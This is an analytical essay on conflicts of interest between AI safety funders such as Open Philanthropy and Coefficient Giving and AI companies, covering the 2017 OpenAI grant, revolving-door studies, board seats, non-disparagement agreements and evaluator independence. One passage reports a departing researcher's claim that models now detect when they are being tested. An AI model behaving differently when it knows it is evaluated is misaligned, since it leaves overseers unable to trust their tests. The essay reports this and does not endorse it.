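A grantmaker who hopes for a job at an AI company may favour the company while still working for the funder. If the grantmaker leaves, some grants may go unmade until a replacement starts, and the funder may keep listening to its former colleague for years. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a grantmaker can be biased without ever leaving, and the departure of a completely honest one can still delay millions of dollars in grants.

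### The OpenAI grant of 2017

The best-documented case of close ties between a safety funder and an AI company is the $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI received the money over three years and could spend it as it liked. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

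Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It wanted to work closely with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised that the grant was so much larger than its others in the field, and explained that this was partly because it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

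Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the end of its explanation. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A shorter notice from Good Ventures mentioned the board seat but none of these ties.

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger partnership. Open Philanthropy then consulted OpenAI's leaders, other AI and safety organisations, and its own technical advisers, who had also strongly influenced its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the right organisations to approach. It didn't name the advisers it consulted, so it is unclear whether Amodei and Christiano gave advice about their own employer.

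A forum commenter later pointed out that nothing in this account suggests that Karnofsky or the two advisers stayed out of the decision. The commenter did not call the grant unprincipled, but thought that such cases damage trust and that funders should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that nobody has to work out how suspicious each case is. Another reader saw no problem and asked whether the grant looked wrong in hindsight, but seems to have thought that everyone involved worked for Open Philanthropy.

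A better defence is that Open Philanthropy's reasons would have made sense to a funder with no friends at OpenAI. There were few organisations to choose from, and DeepMind already belonged to Google. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, so it was not just funding people who agreed with it on everything. It planned to ask before any renewal whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did.

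Close ties existed before the grant was promised, but this doesn't show that they caused it. They did count slightly in its favour, since Open Philanthropy thought that existing relationships between the two staffs would help them communicate. Open Philanthropy also said that a third company, Vicarious, might have qualified, but had published too little for it to know enough about the company. A funder with friends at Vicarious might have known more, so ties can affect a funder's choices even when nobody is doing a friend a favour.

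The case is also poor evidence about grantmakers who hope for a job. Karnofsky never became an OpenAI employee, and the company that eventually hired him did not exist in 2017.

### Grants before and after the departures

Comparing grants before and after January 2025, when Karnofsky joined Anthropic, is a poor test of whether they were affected by his ties to the company. He had stopped overseeing Open Philanthropy's AI grants when his leave began in March 2023, and he left the organization in April 2024. His family tie to Anthropic, through his marriage, was years older than any of these dates. If it made the funder friendlier to Anthropic, the effect would have started long before 2025.

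March 2023 is a better dividing line for his influence, but the funder was also changing in other ways. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that in two years it had more than doubled its staff to about 110, nearly doubled its annual giving to over $750 million, and added five programme areas. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described another major change of direction, as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders had in mind. New staff or a new budget could change the mix of grants even if Anthropic had no influence on it.

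Funding for work that constrains AI companies does not seem to have stopped after Karnofsky left. Technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI and Redwood Research both have large grants. Coefficient Giving has also supported several tests of how well models can hack, and the RAND centre that wrote *Securing Model Weights*, a report on protecting AI models from theft.

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving was looking for grantmakers to strengthen political support for AI governance in the United States. It wanted, among others, campaign strategists who had run or funded issue advocacy. A funder that mainly wanted to protect AI companies would have little reason to hire such a strategist, unless it intended to support only rules that the companies would accept.

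There is less evidence about groups that want the companies to stop. Elmore's accusation about PauseAI US concerns a refusal in 2023, when Karnofsky was still on the funder's staff, and one refusal can't show a change over time. Coefficient Giving's published grants help little, because they leave out the applications it turned down. It might fund testing and research generously but avoid campaigns for a halt, and the total spent on AI safety would still rise. Nobody appears to have published a study that checks for this.

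### A study that could find favouritism

Researchers would need to see unsuccessful applications as well as successful ones, including early ideas that never became full proposals. People who didn't know the outcomes would sort the applications by their likely effect on AI companies, for example by separating campaigns for a halt or strict new laws from research the companies would be glad to use. The funder would supply the decision on each application, the name of the grantmaker and the date of any job talks.

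The study would then compare a grantmaker's decisions in the last year before joining a company with their earlier decisions, and with those of colleagues who stayed. Suppose a grantmaker normally approves half of the applications for work that would constrain companies and half of the applications for other work. In the final year, the approval rate falls to 35% for constraining work and 48% for other work, so it has fallen by 13 percentage points more for constraining work. If the difference was only two points among colleagues who stayed, the estimate of favouritism is 11 points.

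This method accounts for differences in how strict grantmakers are and for changes in the funder's strategy, but not for an honest change of mind. Someone who comes to believe that AI companies do the most important safety work may apply for a job at one and also approve fewer grants to the companies' critics. It would help to compare grantmakers who left for nonprofits such as METR, because they were also about to leave but could not expect shares in an AI company.

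The small number of moves is a bigger obstacle. A simple comparison needs nearly 400 applications before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 50% to 40%. A grantmaker who decided 50 applications a year would need about eight years to reach 400. The more careful comparison described above would need even more applications, and the known moves to Anthropic offer almost none. Several funders would have to pool their records and wait for more people to move, but they could start keeping those records now.

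### What a grantmaker could earn at a company

If the hope of a job affects grants, the effect probably depends on how attractive the job is. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $225,000 to $280,000 for a Program Officer role, which may involve running a large part of a team's strategy and managing several people.

Some policy jobs at Anthropic pay only a little more. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) advertised a job deciding which requests about weapons Claude should refuse, and its *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) advertised one managing access to the models' most sensitive hacking abilities. A grantmaker's skills may fit best at the Anthropic Institute, which publishes research on how AI affects society. Anthropic wanted an analyst there with at least seven years of experience in policy research or similar work.

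Research posts pay much more. Anthropic asked for several years of building technical programmes in *Technical Program Manager, Research* (2026), and for significant engineering experience in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. A grantmaker who funds technical research might qualify, but many who work on policy would not. The table compares the midpoint of each salary range with the midpoint for a Program Officer at Coefficient Giving.

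| Post | Employer | Annual salary | Difference at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program Officer | Coefficient Giving | $225,000–280,000 | – |
| Senior Program Officer | Coefficient Giving | $257,000–319,500 | +14% |
| Program Officer, AI Model Safety | OpenAI Foundation | $220,000–300,000 | +3% |
| Policy design manager | Anthropic | $245,000–285,000 | +5% |
| Senior safeguards policy lead | Anthropic | $285,000–330,000 | +22% |
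| Analyst, Anthropic Institute | Anthropic | $295,000–345,000 | +27% |
| Research programme manager | Anthropic | $365,000–435,000 | +58% |
| Alignment researcher | Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | +68% |

Coefficient Giving's figures include up to $24,500 for a retirement account, so the difference in ordinary salary is probably a little larger. Anthropic also gives its staff equity, which is not in the table. Berger thinks some recruits could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company. Most of that must be equity, because none of these salaries is close to that amount. For a grantmaker with a policy background, the shares and the donation match are therefore a much bigger temptation than the salary.

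The jobs sometimes overlap. In 2025 Anthropic offered $210,000 to $425,000 for someone to lead its fellowship for safety researchers, and it counted grantmaking as relevant experience for a post in its life sciences programme. Coefficient Giving can also match Anthropic's salaries. Its listing *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* offered $319,500 to $416,000 for senior staff who would help decide, among other things, how good a grant must be to get funded.

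### What happens in other professions

Economists have studied several kinds of people who judge companies and later work for them. One kind is credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay and often take jobs at firms they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but found no sign that they did so for other firms. The effect was modest. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) puts it at about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

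The hope of a better job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of securities backed by loans and other assets between 2000 and 2009. Later, 27% of them joined a prestigious investment bank that brought deals to Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected a rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their mistakes.

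Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their colleagues were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. This might only be because better analysts get better jobs, so Kempf separated effort from talent by using sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other products. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

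But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deal were more likely to end up at that bank, although general optimism didn't make analysts more likely to get hired. ProMarket reports her view that analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move, so the harm from favouritism may be smaller than the gain from extra effort.

The evidence of favouritism is stronger at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick the best ones from a favoured firm. The result also held when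 Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions about different firms.

Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other potential employers, namely firms in the same ZIP code as the one that later hired them. They favoured their later employers most in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents granted to those employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

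The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules on company accounts and share trading. Its lawyers who later left for private law firms mostly did not go easy on the industry. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later left for private law firms. When a case led to damages, these lawyers won more than their colleagues, and they did about as well by other measures.

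Lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been the toughest. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28% higher damages, and made criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. deHaan and colleagues think the lawyers were building and showing skills that these firms wanted. They also found some weaker enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and those bound for firms with many former SEC staff. They could not see which cases the SEC had decided not to bring.

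The study also compared lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms with other SEC lawyers, and found no consistent difference in how tough they were. The sample was small, but the result is mildly reassuring about AI company staff who become grantmakers.

### How closely grantmaking resembles these jobs

Credit analysts, patent examiners and SEC lawyers make decisions that directly affect a possible employer or its clients. AI safety grantmakers usually don't, because most of their applicants are nonprofits. Anthropic might benefit if a critic is denied a grant, but it may never find out who turned the critic down. A grantmaker would therefore gain less from favouring a possible employer than a patent examiner would.

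In other ways, patent examiners are uncomfortably similar to grantmakers. Examiners have a lot of discretion, and supervisors mostly approve their decisions. After about two years, examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. The salary gap between a Program Officer and an alignment researcher at Anthropic is proportionally similar, even before equity. Examiners' generosity to nearby firms also suggests that people don't need a particular job offer to go easy on an industry. A grantmaker who might want to work at an AI company one day could try not to annoy any of them.

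The extra effort that Kempf found may be smaller among grantmakers. A bank can see which analysts' ratings needed correcting, but it takes years to find out whether a grant worked, and even then people may disagree. In such a small field, an AI company hiring a grantmaker would probably rely on the person's reputation instead.

Effort to impress a future employer could also have different results in grantmaking than at the SEC. An SEC lawyer shows skill by winning cases against companies. A grantmaker who wants to impress Anthropic's safety team would do better to find excellent researchers than to fund a campaign against the company. The hope of a job could therefore improve research grants but reduce funding for hostile campaigners. Researchers who measured only the average quality of grants might then conclude that the revolving door was working well.

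Favouritism would be particularly hard to see in new projects. Coefficient Giving describes its grantmaking as increasingly proactive, meaning staff decide what ought to exist and then look for people to found it. A grantmaker might never look for a founder for an organisation that AI companies would dislike. Researchers would then have no application or refusal to study, just as deHaan and colleagues had no record of the cases the SEC never brought.

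None of these findings strongly supports banning moves. Kempf thinks a broad ban would reduce analysts' effort more than a narrow rule against joining firms they had recently rated. That narrow rule would rarely apply to grantmakers, because they seldom recommend money for AI companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that restrictions on later jobs may deter talented people from working for the patent office. Funders that already struggle to recruit would have the same worry.

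### What a six-month vacancy delays

Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving average more than $10 million in grants a year each, so a post left empty for six months delays about $5 million of grantmaking if nobody else does the work.

The table applies the same calculation to the higher first-year figures from the job notice and from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

| Grants per year | Delayed by six months' vacancy | Delayed if colleagues do half the work |
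|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $30 million | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

The $5 million estimate is the most cautious, and the only one that is an average for existing staff. All the figures come from recruitment material, which is meant to make the job sound important, but even so, $5 million may be too low. The teams expected to grant $1 billion in 2026 and have roughly 70 staff who work on AI safety, which gives about $14 million each. This is a rough check, because the $1 billion includes biosecurity and not all 70 people make grants.

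A departing grantmaker's colleagues would probably keep processing the largest renewals, because they already know the groups, which might have to dismiss staff if funding lapsed. New groups and projects that exist only as plans in the grantmaker's notes are more likely to wait. Delayed grants of $5 million would be just 0.5% of $1 billion, but a new nonprofit with three months of money left could close before the replacement starts.

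When a grant is delayed, the money is still available later and may have grown. The harm from the delay depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives. Coefficient Giving thinks this may be soon, and has started an internal project to help its staff work faster. If transformative AI does arrive soon, research that starts six months late may miss the period when it would have been most useful.

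Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's moves to Anthropic probably delayed few grants, since neither had a grant portfolio to hand over. Ajeya Cotra's departure in 2025 is more relevant because she had led technical safety grantmaking. Those grants still grew rapidly that year, so a growing team can apparently replace even a senior grantmaker, although they might have grown more if she had stayed.

A grantmaker who leaves for a nonprofit, as Cotra has, creates the same vacancy as one who leaves for Anthropic. The companies add to the problem if their pay makes departures more frequent or replacements harder to find. If they drew away two extra grantmakers a year and each post stayed empty for six months, about $10 million in grants would be delayed each year at the average rate per grantmaker, or $100 million at the highest rate.

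### Influence after leaving

Former grantmakers may still influence grants from their new jobs. They can recommend applicants, comment on proposals when old colleagues ask, or argue against a grant. A safety funder may also use advisers who work at an AI company. In the case of the OpenAI grant, Amodei and Christiano held both roles at once.

Tabakovic and Wollmann note that lobbyists' influence usually comes from past relationships rather than future employment, which suggests that such relationships deserve as much attention as the hope of a job. Past relationships might also explain why deHaan and colleagues found weaker results, though only on some outcomes, among lawyers who later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

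Former SEC lawyers sometimes negotiate with their old agency on behalf of companies. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this can happen when SEC staff review a company's filings, which they do at least once every three years. The staff may ask the company to correct its filings. The company, often with help from outside lawyers, can try to negotiate a milder request, such as improving future filings instead of amending old ones. A lawyer who used to work at the SEC may have a good idea of which requests the staff will drop.

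An Anthropic employee has no such formal role in Coefficient Giving's grant decisions, so any influence would be informal and harder to trace. Karnofsky's would be the hardest to trace, because he led the funder's turn towards catastrophic risks and his ideas may still affect its grants even if he never discusses one with his former colleagues. That influence would have remained if he had retired instead of joining Anthropic. New advice from him after January 2025 on grants that matter to Anthropic would be more worrying.

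If he was still a director then, board minutes should show whether he took part in discussions about AI grants. For other former staff, the funder could record whose opinion a grantmaker asked for and what that person recommended. It could then check whether applicants supported by someone at Anthropic get grants more often than other applicants whom independent reviewers rated equally highly.

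## What information passes between funders and companies

A grantmaker who joins an AI company has to leave the funder's files behind but will remember much of what is in them. Applicants tell grantmakers things they wouldn't publish, such as how many months of funding they have left or which company has stopped cooperating with them. Coefficient Giving asks about likely obstacles and follows up about every six months, so its staff keep hearing such things throughout a grant.

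Company staff know what unreleased models can do, what their colleagues are arguing about, and which policies are about to change. This information could help a funder avoid spending two years' budget on a test that the next model will pass easily.

| Information | Does a move carry it? | Does confidentiality bind it? | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are seeking money | Yes, but it is soon out of date | Unclear | A company can recruit from a group that is running short, and the group loses staff |
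| Private assessments of researchers | Yes, for years | Unclear | Recruiters gain; a researcher with a poor assessment may never learn why a company turned them down |
| Funding plans | Yes, for perhaps a year | Unclear | The company gets early warning of campaigns against it, and the campaigners lose time |
| Unreleased models' abilities | Yes, if the person had access | Yes | The funder gains; the company loses if a competitor finds out |
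| Internal safety disputes | Yes | Partly, since staff can give opinions more freely than details | The funder gains; colleagues who spoke in confidence lose |
| Coming policy changes | Yes, until the company announces them | Usually | The funder and its grantees get time to respond, and the company loses control of the timing |

The last column is mostly inference from who would want the information. No one appears to have documented a case of someone passing it on after one of these moves. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published any rule on what former grantmakers may share, though their contracts may well contain one.

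Karnofsky's knowledge of applicants was probably out of date when he joined Anthropic, because he had stopped overseeing AI grants 22 months earlier. His opinions of particular researchers would have lasted longer. Carlsmith had worked on the beliefs behind the funder's strategy and had already published much of that work.

Staff who move from companies to funders may bring less information than they used to. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, which could be under 4% of its workforce, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

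Anthropic's stock market listing has also made leaks riskier. News about an unreleased model could move the share price, and US law restricts trading on such information. If an employee shared such news with a grantmaker whose foundation holds Anthropic shares, and the foundation then sold some, the employee, the grantmaker and the foundation could all face legal penalties.

### Carlsmith's terms for public writing

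Joe Carlsmith has given the most detailed public account of what someone from a safety funder is allowed to say after joining an AI company. He was used to writing in public and worried that Anthropic would restrict him, so he settled what he could say before he started.

Carlsmith needs the company's approval only for public writing about his work there, including his work on Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that the communications team hasn't approved the piece. He also agreed to keep that team informally updated about any writing on AI he was planning. He showed his post about the move to both employers' communications teams before he published it.

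He felt fairly good about the arrangement but expected some friction. Colleagues can discourage criticism without any formal rule, and readers treat opinions about AI differently when the writer works for an AI company, which can make writing less appealing. He would also be busy, and he would have confidential information, though he didn't expect it to affect his writing on broader questions much. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will see that as a strong reason to leave.

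The approval rule covers the subject that outsiders could learn the most about from Carlsmith. If he decided that Claude's constitution had a serious flaw, he could publish a general essay about designing an AI system's character, but he would need permission to explain what was wrong with the constitution itself. Telling the communications team about his other essays in advance lets the team ask for changes but doesn't give it a veto.

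The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have more freedom. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict what else they publish, including complaints about how it behaved during the review.

The terms Carlsmith describes cover his public writing. He doesn't mention any terms for private conversations with his old colleagues at Coefficient Giving, where presumably only the normal duty to protect company secrets applies. Such a conversation might be more useful to a funder than an essay, and nobody else would know about it.

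### What staff may say about OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have used two kinds of agreement to limit what staff can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is based on public information. OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their rules on criticism since 2024 but still protect their secrets.

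OpenAI's terms were harsher. In May 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quoted a journalist who had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It banned them from ever criticising the company and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

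Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The company told them it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

Some of the people affected had since moved into work that safety funders support. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that tried to establish who was still bound, noted that OpenAI had recently released METR's founder, Beth Barnes, from her non-disparagement agreement. For some time, the head of an organisation that tests AI models was apparently not allowed to criticise one of the main companies making them. Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, confirmed that he had not signed an agreement.

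In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for taking concerns to federal authorities, ThePrint reported. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) now promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, calls it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly assessing how well OpenAI had followed its advice.

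Current and former OpenAI staff are still not allowed to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI makes an exception for disclosures that the law protects, but that exception probably wouldn't cover telling a grantmaker over dinner what an unreleased model can do.

Anthropic's old terms were milder, since it didn't threaten vested equity. One of its co-founders wrote in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them that June. He said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention these terms. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss them, and that Anthropic had since released him. Carlsmith thought the secret agreements were bad and that the co-founder's first statement was misleading, though he noted that the co-founder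 had later clarified it.

Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may still offer non-disparagement agreements, but they can't stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from saying that the agreements exist. This leaves unclear what people who move between funders and companies can say. For example, a former employee who thought Anthropic was using donations to win over its critics might have trouble showing that this was a safety concern.

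Anthropic also has a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, and must tell its board about the reports every quarter. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated version that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. These reports stay inside the company, so a funder would hear about them only if Anthropic chose to publish something.

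California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require protections for whistleblowers. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can criticise it openly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned after four months and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

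Coxon said in an interview that models now detect when someone is testing them and that staff deal with this every day, which could help a funder decide whether to pay for more tests. But he mostly gave opinions rather than secrets, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His case shows that people can speak out, but it is not evidence of how many others have stayed silent.

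### A grantmaker on Anthropic's board

A funder's employee can learn a company's plans by sitting on its board. Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy while he was a director of Anthropic. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that he was leaving the board "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". It is unclear when he joined, but the company thanked him for his guidance during its first phase of growth, so he had probably been there for some time.

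Muehlhauser explained that the Anthropic board seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy work, which puzzled some observers. One thought that if an Anthropic director couldn't be associated with a push for strong regulation, something was wrong at Anthropic. Another had the impression that Open Philanthropy's policy grants mostly went to things Anthropic supported anyway, and thought the board seat was the more important job.

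Information is a bigger problem than these objections imply. Suppose Muehlhauser had learned as an Anthropic director that the company would oppose a bill, and a nonprofit had then asked his team at Open Philanthropy for money to campaign for it. Directors generally have a legal duty to keep board discussions confidential, so he could not normally have warned Open Philanthropy or the nonprofit without Anthropic's permission. But he could hardly have forgotten what he knew when assessing the application. Anthropic might also have wondered whether it could discuss its lobbying plans freely in front of him. There is no public record of any special agreement about what he could share, or of which grants he stayed out of.

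Muehlhauser was probably on Anthropic's board in 2023, when Open Philanthropy turned down Elmore's proposal for work on a pause. That is a closer tie than Karnofsky's marriage or Moskovitz's investment, because Muehlhauser worked on policy grants while owing duties to Anthropic. Nothing public shows whether he took part in the refusal.

Two members of the trust that selects some of Anthropic's directors also left around that time. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he ran, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Within about six months, three people with influential jobs in AI policy had given up positions overseeing Anthropic.

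Anthropic must now brief the trust regularly on model training, tests of what the models can do, and its analysis of the risks. A trustee who also worked for a safety funder would hear a lot that the funder's other staff could not. Coefficient Giving's public summary discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, but the clause doesn't cover seats on company boards or on trusts like this one.

### Conferences, recruiters and friends

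Most contact between funders and companies does not require a contract or board seat. Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". For example, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026.

The three recruiters among them had a reason to talk to grantmakers. A grantmaker who has just reviewed 20 research proposals can say who wrote the best one, and may know whose grant ends soon. Even a casual recommendation could give Anthropic some of the benefit of hiring the grantmaker. In return, the grantmaker might hear which research the company would use if somebody did it.

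All of this is inferred, since a registration list records who planned to attend, not what anyone said. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have to disclose close friends, but someone they meet once a year at a conference would probably not count as one.

Muehlhauser has defended this general kind of quiet work. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, he argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include AI companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He thought public argument might also be necessary, but was only a small part of the work. He was describing his own field. Quiet work doesn't have to involve sharing secrets, but people who write rules for AI companies need to know how the companies operate.

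### What grantees may hold back

Funders are likely to choose better grants if they understand the companies. Someone who has watched a safety team work at Anthropic, for example, can tell an applicant that the company solved a problem last year, or that nobody there would use the proposed tool. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic partly to get this kind of practical knowledge. The benefit is plausible, but there seems to be no public example of a funder making or refusing a grant because of something it learned from company staff.

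The opposite worry is that grantees will hide their criticism of a company if they think the grantmaker may soon work there. The evidence for this is also thin. One forum commenter had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to argue publicly for AI safety policies, for fear of the effect on Anthropic. Another user asked for specific examples. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that the funder's grantees criticised AI companies too rarely. Fear could explain that, but so could agreement with the companies or a wish to keep access to their models.

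There is slightly better evidence that conflicts of interest can deter a group from taking a funder's money. In the discussion under lukeprog's post, Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had supported the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, and was open to doing so again. A commenter replied that the centre had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. The commenter didn't say what the conflicts were, but Christiano was married to Ajeya Cotra, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so they may have had nothing to do with AI companies.

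Another commenter guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy would matter much less. The comment was about criticising donors, not AI companies, but applicants who are already careful about what they say to a donor may also be careful with a grantmaker who has friends at Anthropic.

Grantees are most likely to hold back in private communication with their funders. For example, a nonprofit that believes a company misled its testers could say so in its next update to its funder, or it could write that access problems delayed the work. If it expects the grantmaker to join that company within a year, it has good reason to choose the vaguer wording. The funder may then learn more from its contacts at the company but less from the grantees it pays to check what the company's staff say.

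## Whether outsiders trust the funders less

A safety funder can be independent of AI companies without outsiders believing it. It is independent if its staff and grantees could reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion about a company without suffering for it. Whether outsiders believe this matters in itself, because most groups that safety funders support have no power over the companies. If METR concludes that a model is dangerous, the finding changes little unless lawmakers, customers or other companies believe it.

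Readers increasingly have to take such findings on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, because the company can't publish everything relevant to its models' safety. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a reader who doubts METR's motives can't check whether it chose the right one.

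Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also makes two objections that don't depend on these ties, which are that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

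Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture doesn't need grants from safety funders, but Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. But government money is not always separate from the safety funders. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critique from June 2026, the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy. The critique adds that no regulator makes AI safety groups disclose who funds them.

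### The "Anthropic Foundation" and other accusations

In September 2026 Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger denied it and said that Coefficient Giving compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation and works on many of the same problems, and that Jacob Trefethen had left Coefficient Giving to join that foundation.

Berger's answer is decent evidence that Coefficient Giving is not fighting OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it would be tough on Anthropic. Smith's question shows that the idea is circulating, but Smith didn't say who had the impression, so it's unclear how many people believe it.

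Press coverage of Karnofsky's move to Anthropic focused on his family. Mathews and Goldman wrote that the company had "quietly hired" its president's husband, and counted three close relatives in influential roles there. They described Open Philanthropy as one of the largest funders in effective altruism, a movement under scrutiny since the collapse of FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic. But they did not suggest that Karnofsky's new job had affected any grant. A reader might have become more suspicious of Anthropic's hiring than of Open Philanthropy.

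Political attacks have been much broader. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as one of "the good guys".

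Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and these advocates often criticize it, so Kwon's allegation is weak evidence of what a disinterested outsider would think.

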